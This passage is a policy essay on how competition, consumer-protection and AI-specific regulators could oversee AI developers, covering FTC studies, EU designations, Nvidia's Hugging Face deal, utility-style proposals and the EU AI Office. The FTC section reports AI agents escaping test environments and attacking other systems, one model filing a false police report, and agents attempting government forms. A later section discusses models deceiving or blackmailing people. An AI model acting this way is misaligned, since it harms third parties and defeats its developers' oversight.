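The same laws apply to AI in schools. Google announced in November 2026 that it would switch off Gemini by default for pupils' accounts, but a school that wants Google's search engine has to accept the AI features built into it. At a Senate hearing in December, Chris Mufarrige, the president's nominee to the FTC, suggested that the agency was looking into this. Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*, a translated Reuters report, adds that a dominant company can be liable for tying products in a way that harms competition. Mufarrige also mentioned the federal law on children's online privacy. The FTC enforces both that law and competition law, so it could act on a problem that school boards can only complain about.

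### What the market studies found

A market study lets an authority learn about an industry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The FTC can order companies to hand over information for such a study. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* describes a recent example in which nine companies had 45 days to reply. An authority with this power could ask every large developer which banks, hospitals and schools use its models. The answers would show how many institutions across the economy depend on these models, which sector regulators cannot determine.

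The CMA's first review, in September 2023, described a market that could still develop well or badly, and proposed principles for keeping it competitive, such as access to data and computing power and the freedom to switch between models. By April 2024 the CMA was more worried. It had counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, and feared that these companies could restrict access to chips, data and cloud services, or use their phones, apps and search engines to steer people towards favoured models. Neither review ordered a company to change anything.

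In July 2024 the CMA, the European Commission, the Justice Department and the FTC published a joint statement on competition in generative AI. They shared the CMA's concerns about scarce inputs, partnerships and the extension of existing market power. They also agreed to look for fair dealing and products that work with competitors' products, among other things. Each authority would still apply its own law, and the statement did not bind companies or commit the authorities to joint cases.

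The FTC's study of cloud companies and AI developers had started that January. It covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). FTC staff reported a year later that the cloud companies had acquired substantial stakes, revenue-sharing rights and, in some cases, consultation or exclusivity rights. The developers had committed to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it costly to switch clouds, leave other developers short of computing power and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers.

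The report did not conclude that the partnerships were illegal, but it was valuable because the contracts are private, and neither a customer nor a sector regulator could have compared them. However, a study only leads to change if someone acts on it, and some of the terms changed without intervention. For example, OpenAI now sells its models through clouds other than Microsoft's.

### Rules for designated platforms

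Europe and Britain set rules in advance because dominance cases took so long. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. A gatekeeper must not, for example, unfairly rank its own products above competitors'.

Under the DMA, the Commission can presume that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three numerical tests:

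1. Size. It has had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the same service in at least three member states.
2. Reach. The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
3. Durability. The service has met the test of reach in each of the last three years.

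The Commission can also designate a smaller or newer company after a longer investigation. But the service has to be on the DMA's list of core platform services, which includes search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants, but not foundation models. The law firm Hausfeld argues in *Regulating artificial intelligence* that ChatGPT or Claude might count as a virtual assistant. The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that handles requests and, in doing so, gives access to other services or controls devices. An assistant that books a train through another company's app fits this definition better than one that only answers questions. A model that a hospital software company reaches through an API fits the definition poorly.

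In its first review of the DMA, in April 2026, the Commission decided not to add generative AI to the list. It thought broad changes were premature after two years of application, according to Tech Policy Press. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the Commission intends to use the existing law instead, with more attention to cloud services and AI. Crofts (2026) reported in *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation* that in June Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were giving the Commission user numbers for their assistants, which could lead to designation. No AI model or assistant was a designated service under the DMA at that point.

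On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under a different law, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). OpenAI counted about 159 million monthly users of its search function in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI has four months to meet the additional rules, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors, mental health and elections, and paying for an independent audit every year. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide revenue for violations.

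The DSA does more for safety than the DMA, and it applies to services in any sector. But ChatGPT's designation is based on what it offers the public. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the new duties as applying to its search function. The designation would not require an audit of a loan system that a bank built on the same underlying model.

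Britain's rules are more flexible. Under the regime that took effect in January 2025, the CMA may give strategic market status to a company that has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance. Only companies with turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK qualify. When the CMA designated Google in search in October 2025, it included the AI summaries in Google's results but left out the Gemini assistant, which it promised to keep under review. Its powers over Google's AI therefore depended on which product the AI appeared in.

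So far the advance rules have helped AI developers more than they have restrained them. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google under the DMA to share search data with competitors, and chatbots with search functions can qualify for the data. Supporters of open markets want this kind of measure from competition law because it gives a challenger data it could not easily collect itself, without requiring the Commission to supervise the challenger's model.

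### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the best-known website for sharing open AI models. By September 2026, users had posted at least 3 million models there and more than 200,000 companies used the site, according to Nvidia figures in UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. Nvidia agreed that month to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The purchase matters for oversight because open models are one of the main ways customers can avoid depending on OpenAI or Anthropic. If the site steered developers towards Nvidia's chips, those customers could become dependent on Nvidia instead.

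Ten civil society organisations have written to European competition authorities, Bologa reports. They fear that Europe's open models could come to depend on CUDA, the proprietary Nvidia software that the company's chips rely on. But Euronews (2026) points out that European developers without the money to train models like OpenAI's could find Hugging Face's tools valuable, and that Nvidia already gives away dozens of models. Nvidia has also promised that Hugging Face will keep working with a range of chip, cloud and AI providers. It has some commercial reason to keep this promise, since an active open platform creates demand for chips, but it would have more reason to break it if AMD or Google started to take a large share of that demand.

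Despite the price, the deal falls below the EU's thresholds for automatic review. The main test requires at least two of the merging companies to have EU turnover above €250 million each. According to Bologa, Hugging Face earns about $150 million a year worldwide, or roughly €130 million. A second test has a lower limit of €100 million in the EU, but Hugging Face would need more than three-quarters of its sales in Europe to meet it, along with minimum sales in several member states. Nvidia is paying about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue. Much of the value lies in users who pay nothing, so turnover does not reflect it.

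The Commission can also review small deals when a member state asks it to under Article 22 of the EU merger regulation. It used to accept requests from countries that could not have reviewed the deal themselves. In September 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission could not accept such requests. Seven countries then withdrew their requests to review Microsoft's deal with Inflection, and the Commission dropped the case.

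Italy's competition authority can call in a deal below the national thresholds if it sees concrete risks to competition and the deal meets other conditions, including one on size. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, one way to meet the size condition is a combined worldwide turnover of at least €5 billion, which any Nvidia purchase satisfies. In 2024 Italy called in Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software manages AI chips, and referred it to the European Commission. The Commission cleared the deal in five weeks, but Nvidia still sued to get a ruling against the referral.

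Nvidia argues that Italy's call-in power is loosely defined and discretionary, so companies cannot know in advance whether a deal needs approval (*Nvidia takes EU antitrust regulators to court for probing AI startup Run:ai*, Reuters report published by CNA). At a hearing in March 2026, the judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the Italian decision in Italy (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*). The General Court is due to rule on 16 December.

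If the Commission wins, Italy or another country with a similar power could refer the Hugging Face deal in the same way, but a win for Nvidia may close that route. The losing side could appeal. Germany and Austria require companies to notify some expensive deals regardless of the target's revenue, if the target does enough business in the country. Either country might still be able to refer a deal if the Commission loses, because the referral would not depend on a discretionary call-in.

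The Run:ai decision also shows what the Commission would have to prove. It found that Nvidia was dominant in data-centre graphics chips but cleared the purchase. According to Data Center Dynamics, it reasoned that Nvidia would have neither the technical ability nor the incentive to make its chips work badly with competing software, and that customers had enough alternatives to Run:ai. The point about alternatives may not apply to Hugging Face, which has a much larger following. The Booking judgment also helps the Commission, since Nvidia would be using a business in which it is not dominant to protect one in which it is. But the court tied that judgment closely to the hotel market, and the Commission would need evidence that the same thing happens with chips.

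The United States has fewer problems with jurisdiction because its filing rules depend mainly on the value of a deal. Justice Department officials have asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. They also want to know how Nvidia might use the site to harm competitors, what leverage it would gain and who competes with Hugging Face. If developers could easily move their models to another site, Nvidia would gain little from favouring its own chips.

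A wider investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden and continues. Officials have explored whether the company offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Nvidia expects to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027, which gives the department some months to decide. An authority could accept Nvidia's promise of openness as a legally binding condition. Otherwise, customers could do little if Nvidia broke the promise.

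### Can consumer law deal with unsafe models?

Keeping Hugging Face open would protect choice, but it would not make the models there safe. Competition law has no test for safety, and if every developer's model leaked medical records, hospitals would gain nothing by switching. Supporters of relying on general authorities respond that consumer law covers this problem, and the FTC is now testing that claim.

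The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments and attacked other systems, including Hugging Face's. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that on 14 October the agency sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation also covers METR, an independent research group that OpenAI and Anthropic used to analyse the incidents.

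The FTC can act against deceptive practices, which are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. It has used its powers against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect customers' data, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency would have a similar case if an AI agent exposed a bank's customer accounts because its developer had neglected basic safeguards.

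Other incidents are harder to fit into these categories. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) collects US press reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false report of a murder to the Philadelphia police in July, and that Anthropic's agents tried to fill in visa forms on a State Department website. The immediate victims were public bodies, not consumers. The FTC could argue that the public was also likely to suffer, but it would have to show a substantial injury.

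The FTC could also bring a deception claim against a developer that told customers it kept its models securely contained when it knew it did not, even if nobody was hurt. The request for marketing documents is consistent with that approach. Eight states used a similar theory on 14 October, when they sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT. However, laws against misleading promises constrain a developer less if it promises little about safety.

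Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has said that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do. He told Reuters in September that logs showed the systems were following instructions, not acting on their own. This makes the legal question easier, because a company that gives a tool harmful instructions is responsible in the ordinary way. It is still unclear how the FTC would treat an agent that did something its developer had neither asked for nor foreseen.

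By early November the FTC had taken no formal action against either company. But the investigation started within months of the incidents, far sooner than a typical dominance case, and it may already affect the developers. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic told potential investors the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. Companies disclose many unlikely risks to investors, so this is weak evidence that design changes are coming.

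If the FTC wins or settles a case, it can impose an order that usually lasts twenty years. Its data security orders have required companies to run a security programme and have outsiders assess it every two years. A similar order would give the FTC something close to continuing supervision of a developer. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but it can fine one for breaking an order.

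In October President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, gave all AI companies a new duty to notify the government immediately when incidents happen. Ferguson also agrees that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. But the FTC has no general power to examine a model before its release, and can seek an order only when it has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law or is about to.

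## The case for regulating foundation models like public utilities

People who want to regulate foundation models like electricity or telephone service think competition law leaves customers exposed to powerful suppliers that have done nothing illegal. For example, internet providers complained that AT&T charged them a high wholesale price for its lines while selling its own internet service cheaply, so that they could not compete. In 2009 the US Supreme Court rejected their claim because AT&T had no duty to deal with them in the wholesale market. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) warn that a model developer could squeeze the companies that build on its model in a similar way. They would rather have agencies write rules in advance than rely only on judges, who decide one case at a time and have little expertise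 in new technology.

AI is now often compared to a utility. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". The comparison does not settle whether AI needs a regulator, since people also depend on food and buy it from shops that set their own prices. Sitaraman asks which layers of the AI industry warrant regulation and which of a utility regulator's tools suit each layer. These tools can be used separately, so a law could, for example, require equal access without regulating prices.

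### Vipra and Korinek's two-part proposal

Vipra and Korinek made their proposal in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of other models. In the first part, regulators would keep the market contestable by stopping the leaders from adding barriers to those the technology already creates. They would watch exclusive cloud contracts and early access to new models, such as the access OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley before their competitors. They would also regularly collect information on developers' costs, to discourage predatory pricing, and limit contract terms that keep engineers from moving to a competitor.

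If these measures failed, authorities could break companies up by function, as the United States did with AT&T. They could, for example, bar investors in frontier developers from also investing in computing power or in businesses such as search.

The second part would hold the leading providers to standards that competition might not enforce:

- Price. The regulator could cap prices or revenue, or let the company propose prices and approve them.
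- Quality. The government could set minimum standards for safety, privacy and performance, and require audits. Providers would have to minimise outages and report them.
- Access. Similar customers would get the same service at the same price, and a provider could not favour its own applications.
- Disclosure. Providers would reveal basic facts such as a model's size and the kinds of data used to train it, along with test results and safety precautions. Researchers would get more permissive access than commercial customers.

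Governments could make these standards conditions of a licence to operate, and revoke the licence if a model caused specified harms. Vipra and Korinek also draw on banking rules, which require banks to hold capital in proportion to their risks. Developers might similarly have to spend a proportionate amount on safety research.

Some of these rules have a long history. The US Federal Power Act forbids electricity companies to give any customer undue preference, and an EU directive of 2002 let national regulators impose access requirements on communications networks. Vipra and Korinek were cautious about full utility regulation, but thought it might become desirable if frontier models grew important enough to the economy. They based their case for safety standards on the dangers of the technology, so it applies whether or not the models become that important.

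Vipra and Korinek softened their proposal as the market changed. A March 2024 draft replaced "natural monopoly" in the abstract with "concentration". By that November, 16 labs had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra (2024) described "fierce competition" among them in *Concentrating Intelligence*. That version omits price caps and licences from its remedies. Price caps would have had little effect then, since many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of answering requests.

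*Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), the revision published in *Economic Policy*, keeps the comparison with electricity, the duty to give customers equal access, and the scrutiny of vertical integration. It adds common API standards, so that business customers can switch models more easily, and some sharing of data and research results. It also suggests giving outsiders quick access to the leading companies' most capable tools, because a lab with the best model can use it to develop the next one faster, and a small lead could grow into a monopoly. Korinek and Vipra still expect that economies of scale may lead to more concentration, so their change looks more like a decision to wait on price and licensing than a rejection of the utility comparison.

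### Different rules for different layers

Narechania and Sitaraman want to regulate the whole supply chain, not only the models. They describe its four layers and suggest regulatory tools for the first three.

| Layer | Companies with the most power | Proposed tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | ASML in chipmaking machines, TSMC in manufacturing, Nvidia in design | Subsidies that help new producers, equal treatment of customers while chips are scarce |
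| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Separation from models and applications, equal access at published prices, easier switching, a public cloud |
| Data and models | A small group of developers | Equal access for companies that build applications, common APIs, shared training, public datasets |
| Applications | Many companies, some of which also own models | Mostly indirect, through the rules on the layers below |

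Structural separation bars a company from certain lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railways from carrying goods from companies they had a stake in, with one commodity exempt. This stopped a railway that owned a mine, for example, from giving its own coal better service than a competitor's. Narechania and Sitaraman think separation would be most useful between cloud computing and the layers above it. Google would presumably have to separate its cloud business from its Gemini models, and Amazon might have to sell its stake in Anthropic. The Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) also recommends taking cloud computing away from the largest platforms and regulating it as a utility.

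Separation is simple to enforce, since a regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business. But it gives up the benefits of integration. Korinek and Vipra point out that an integrated company can avoid charging a separate markup at each stage and can control quality better. Google's chips give Nvidia some competition, which a strict separation of chips from everything else would have prevented. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that the effects of combining chips and cloud are uncertain and are willing to leave that combination alone for now.

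Equal-access rules let a company own several layers but require it to treat its competitors as well as it treats itself. Utilities historically had to publish their prices and stick to them. These rules are harder to enforce than separation, because someone has to detect unequal treatment, and a small software company may be afraid to report the supplier it depends on. Narechania and Sitaraman consider equal access a second-best answer to self-preferencing, but they would also apply it to separated companies, which could still favor some customers over others.

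Interoperability rules require competing systems to work together. When telephone companies had to let customers keep their numbers, switching companies became much easier. A common API could similarly let a hospital software company switch from an OpenAI model to a Google one without rewriting much of its program. The company would still have to retest its product, since two models can give different answers to the same request.

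Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest requiring competitors to train a shared model while each keeps its data on its own machines, a technique called federated learning. This would prevent one company from building a lasting advantage on its users' data. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, doubt that user data still gives much advantage. Developers now improve models largely by having them attempt problems with answers a computer can check, so well-designed problems matter more than a large number of users. If this is right, federated learning would solve a problem that has mostly disappeared, but common APIs would still be useful.

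### Public provision

A public option is a service that the government offers alongside private ones, as public schools do. Narechania and Sitaraman propose one for cloud computing. A university lab could rent computing power from the government if private providers charged too much or reserved scarce chips for their own products. Japan was already planning a public supercomputer for AI companies in 2023. The professors were less sure about the National AI Research Resource, an American plan to give researchers access to computing power. When they wrote, the plan left open whether the government would run the computers or buy the service from the large cloud companies. Buying it would help researchers but also send more money to the companies whose power worried Narechania and Sitaraman.

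Goldstein and Salib are sceptical of a government competitor in frontier models. Private investment is already enormous, and a public lab would have to compete for the same few engineers, some of whom were reportedly offered $100 million by Meta. They would support a government project with a specific goal that private companies neglect. A public cloud for university research could be such a project, because it can be useful without training the world's best model.

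Narechania and Sitaraman also discuss cooperatives, which are companies owned by their customers. Customers have little reason to overcharge themselves, and any profit returns to them. Universities and non-profit organisations might jointly own a research cloud, or users might govern a model. Goldstein and Salib reply that frontier developers have no profits to distribute, since they spend far more on research than they earn.

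Some politicians would go beyond a public option. Bridge Michigan's *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI* reports that El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in 2026, wanted both public ownership of AI and utility-style regulation of the companies. It also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump had shown interest in public ownership. Ownership would give the government influence over a developer's decisions, but also a financial interest in the company it was supposed to control.

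### How a regulator would set a price

In this invented example, training models costs $10 billion a year, answering requests costs $2 per unit of one million tokens, and customers buy 5 billion units a year.

| | One company | Two equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Answering requests | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Total cost | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| Average cost per unit | $4 | $6 |

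One company can serve the whole market for $10 billion less than two could, which makes this a natural monopoly. But an unregulated monopolist might charge far more than $4. Economists would ideally set the price at $2, so that anyone willing to pay the cost of serving them would get the service. At that price, however, the company would take in $10 billion and spend $20 billion, so it would not train another model unless taxpayers covered the loss.

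Regulators of electricity and water companies usually deal with this problem through rate-of-return regulation, which lets a company recover its costs and earn a fair profit on its investment. The formula is

R = O + D + rB

- R is the revenue the company may collect in a year.
- O is its operating cost.
- D is depreciation, the part of the investment that customers pay back that year.
- B is the rate base, the investment that customers have not yet paid back.
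- r is the rate of return the regulator allows on that investment.

Suppose the company has spent $30 billion on a model that will be useful for three years, and the regulator allows a 10% return. Operating costs are $10 billion, depreciation is $10 billion a year, and the first-year return is 10% of $30 billion, or $3 billion. The company may collect $23 billion, or $4.60 per unit. The $0.60 above the average cost in the table goes to the investors.

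If the model is instead expected to be obsolete after one year, customers have to pay back the whole $30 billion in that year, so depreciation rises to $30 billion and allowed revenue to $43 billion. The price nearly doubles to $8.60, although the model, the training bill and the number of customers are the same and only the forecast of the model's useful life has changed.

A regulator can reasonably forecast how long a power station will run, which may be decades. For a model, it would have to guess when something better will appear. If it assumed three years and the model lasted one, the company would have recovered only $10 billion of its $30 billion. If it assumed one year and the model lasted three, customers would pay far too much in the first year, although the regulator could correct this by lowering the price later. The company knows more about its next model than the regulator does,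 and it would gain from predicting a short life for the current one.

Operating costs also change quickly. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI's updates to GPT-4 cut the cost of generating a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. In the example, a similar fall would reduce the cost of serving one unit from $2 to $0.16. Assuming a three-year life, the company would then need only $13.8 billion in the first year. If the regulator left the price at $4.60, the company would collect $9.2 billion more than the formula intended, even if demand did not grow. If the regulator corrected the price immediately, the company would gain nothing from becoming more efficient.

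Vipra and Korinek recognise several of these difficulties. A regulator may not know the company's true costs or the right rate of return. A rate that is too high encourages wasteful investment. If investors would accept 8% and the regulator allows 10%, every additional $10 billion in the rate base brings them $200 million a year more than they require. Political pressure can instead hold prices so low that the company spends too little or lets quality decline.

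Differences in quality also make prices hard to regulate. A unit of electricity is the same whichever power station produces it, but a million tokens from a new model may be worth much more than a million from an old one. Capping the price per token could encourage a developer to offer a worse model at the permitted price. The regulator would need to set a price for each level of quality and revise those prices with every major release.

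Price control is easiest when technology is stable. If models quickly become obsolete because competitors keep releasing better ones, customers can switch and probably do not need a price regulator. The hardest case is a monopolist that replaces its own model every year, because its customers need protection and its costs are hard to predict.

### Innovation, incumbents and timing

Goldstein and Salib think that putting one regulated company in charge of frontier models would be "a disaster for AI". Even leading experts disagree about how to improve the technology, so companies need to place large bets, most of which will fail. Rate-of-return regulation makes such bets unattractive. In their example, a company that risks $30 billion on a new model can earn $3 billion in the first year if it succeeds, but may lose all $30 billion if it fails. The regulator could add the cost of failed training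 runs to the rate base, but then customers would pay for the failures.

Goldstein and Salib cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won a Nobel Prize in 2025. In Aghion and Howitt's work, innovation is strongest when companies face enough competition to make them improve but not so much that they cannot profit from improving. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the frontier market may already be close to this level of competition, with about four leading companies and others that catch up within months.

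Narechania and Sitaraman answer that regulation can increase innovation among the companies that use a model. Rules that separated internet lines from internet services, and required equal treatment, helped online services grow. Without such rules, investors may avoid start-ups that a dominant company is likely to copy or drive out of business. The two sides are partly discussing different innovators, since price control mainly affects the company that trains the next model, while equal access mainly helps a start-up that builds medical or banking software on it. Goldstein and Salib accept that measures to increase competition fit their analysis better than price and quality regulation does, though for now they would prefer to do nothing about market power.

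Utility regulation can also protect the companies it is supposed to restrain, by limiting the entry of competitors. In *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief that preceded their article, Sitaraman and Narechania include such limits among the possible tools. They give three reasons: to keep unsafe companies out, to ensure that everyone gets service, and to prevent wasteful duplication. American railways once built competing tracks at great expense, fought over prices and went bankrupt, leaving some lines abandoned.

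In the invented example, the duplication argument would give a regulator a strong reason to refuse a second developer. Under the formula, two equal companies with three-year models would need $18 billion each, and the price would rise from $4.60 to $7.20. But the same reasoning might have led a regulator to refuse Elon Musk's company xAI, which Korinek and Vipra list third among the leading labs within 17 months of its founding. The added cost per unit also shrinks as the market grows. If customers bought 20 billion units instead of 5 billion, the average cost would be $2.50 with one company and $3 with two, and most customers would probably pay the extra 50 cents to have a choice of supplier.

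The 2024 article does not list entry limits among its utility tools. A government could also apply utility duties to the largest providers without requiring a licence from anyone else, which would avoid most of this objection. Vipra and Korinek admit that demanding standards could increase concentration, and they expect competition authorities to counteract the effect. Close ties between the regulator and a few large companies could also lead to regulatory capture.

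Goldstein and Salib's most basic objection is that the diagnosis is wrong or at least premature, because companies can make models nearly as good as the best ones within about six months and at much lower cost. Narechania and Sitaraman worry more about waiting. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments know too little to regulate a technology well early in its life, and by the time they know enough, the industry is powerful enough to resist. But if governments act early and create a price regulator for a monopoly that never arrives, the regulator may be hard to abolish.

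Both sides see more concentration in chips and cloud computing than in models. After the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* described the model layer as "more competitive" than those two. Goldstein and Salib agree but don't predict whether the difference will last. This is a reason to start utility rules with cloud computing, where costs are also easier to measure because the product is mainly machines and electricity. For models, a legislature could pass a law now that allows price control only if customers lose their alternatives. The regulator would then not need new powers from politicians whom a monopolist had spent years lobbying.

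### Duties that work without price control

Several of the proposed duties do not require a regulator to know what a model cost to train. A regulator could require developers to report outages, explain their causes and give notice before withdrawing a version that customers rely on. The EU's DORA rules could eventually secure some of this for banks, but a general duty would also cover the maker of the X-ray tool and the company that sells tutoring software to schools. Vipra and Korinek think reliability rules would be most useful to businesses that cannot easily switch models. Requirements to disclose test results and support common APIs do not depend on a price formula either, and all of these duties would be useful in a market with several suppliers.

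Equal access has attracted the most recent support. Vanderbilt University's *AI Neutrality* (2026) proposes a neutrality duty for developers that supply models to other companies' applications. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) proposes forbidding unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality. Wheeler formerly chaired the US communications regulator. Ramzanali works at the Vanderbilt institute that Sitaraman directs, so much of this support comes from a small circle. Ramzanali conceded to the Senate in July that telephone and internet regulation is far from a perfect analogy, but argued that it offers useful precedents (*Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2026).

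Charging every customer the same price does not always protect competitors. Suppose a developer charges every customer, including its own medical software division, $10 for a unit of model use that costs $2 to serve. A clinic's X-ray tool uses ten units a month, so a competing toolmaker pays the developer $100 a month per clinic. The developer's own division sells its tool for $80 a month. The division makes a loss on paper, but the company as a whole receives $80 and spends $20 on serving the units. The competitor cannot match that price without losing money.

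A regulator could prevent this by requiring the developer to charge at least as much for its own tool as the price of the model access it uses plus the other costs of providing it. In the example, the tool would have to cost more than $100. The regulator would not need to decide whether $10 is a fair price for a unit or how long the model will last. But if every model were expensive, hospitals would still pay too much, and only more competition or direct price control could help them.

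Equal access rules also need exceptions, since a developer should not have to serve a customer who is planning a cyberattack. But a developer might use the same exception to cut off a competitor in the name of safety. To tell legitimate refusals from anticompetitive ones, the regulator would need people who can judge what a model can do and how dangerous a particular use would be.

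## The case for a public regulator of AI developers

Some people want a public body that can assess a model's capabilities and give orders to its developer. Their main reason is that they think the gravest dangers arise during development, before any hospital, bank or school has bought the model. Prices and equal access matter less to their case.

### Why supervise developers directly

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that customers can do little about the most worrying properties of frontier models because those properties form in training. A bank can test whether a model sorts loan applications fairly, but it has no realistic way to find out whether the model would deceive people if it had something to gain. Rules about how people use AI would also fail to protect customers from a system that blackmailed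 them.

Other dangers never involve a customer. A foreign government might steal a developer's methods, or a developer might set an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests. A medicines or banking regulator has no product to examine in any of these cases.

The case for a single regulator is that few people understand frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan count between five and ten American companies at the frontier, and a small expert staff could get to know all of them. Staffing dozens of agencies with such experts would be much harder. Supervision would also be harder if thirty companies trained such models.

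Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that experts disagree about how to measure some of these dangers, and about whether experiments in which models deceived their developers predict how models will behave elsewhere. They conclude that regulation should first aim to find out more. This is a stronger argument for a duty to report than for a power to ban.

### How the EU divides the work

The EU already has a regulator of this kind. Under its AI Act, national authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning the products that people use. The European Commission alone supervises providers of general-purpose models, the Act's name for foundation models. It does this through its AI Office, which is part of the Commission and not an independent agency. According to the Commission, the rules cover any provider that puts a model on the EU market, even one based outside the EU.

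Every provider has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most also have to document the model and tell companies that build on it, such as the maker of an X-ray tool, what it can and cannot do. Providers of free, open models are exempt from these last two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers large enough to affect the whole Union.

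The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. A company with 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would reach that number in about 29 days. *Recital 111* of the Act's preamble calls computing power one of the relevant approximations for what a model can do. The count includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, so a model that takes 9 × 10^24 operations to pre-train and 2 × 10^24 to fine-tune exceeds the threshold.

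A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's actual capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Providers must notify the AI Office within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes, so the Office should often hear about a powerful model before anyone can use it.

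The provider of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

### What the AI Office can order

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has had three main powers over model providers:

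1. Information. It can demand documents about the model and how the provider tested it.
2. Evaluation. It can examine the model itself, through an API or by other technical means, and can ask for the source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that it can appoint outside experts from its scientific panel to do the work.
3. Measures. It can ask the provider to obey the rules or reduce a serious risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

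A provider that refuses what the law calls a "request" risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in sales, the maximum would be €600 million. Before making a formal request, the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which may settle the matter.

Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model. This spares them a wait, but people may already depend on a model by the time the Commission uses its strongest power, which is to have the model withdrawn or recalled. If thousands of businesses use it, a withdrawal would hurt them as well as the developer. Financial supervisors face the same difficulty with critical suppliers. A recall would achieve less with an open model, because the provider cannot delete the copies people have downloaded.

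### Applications from the model's own provider

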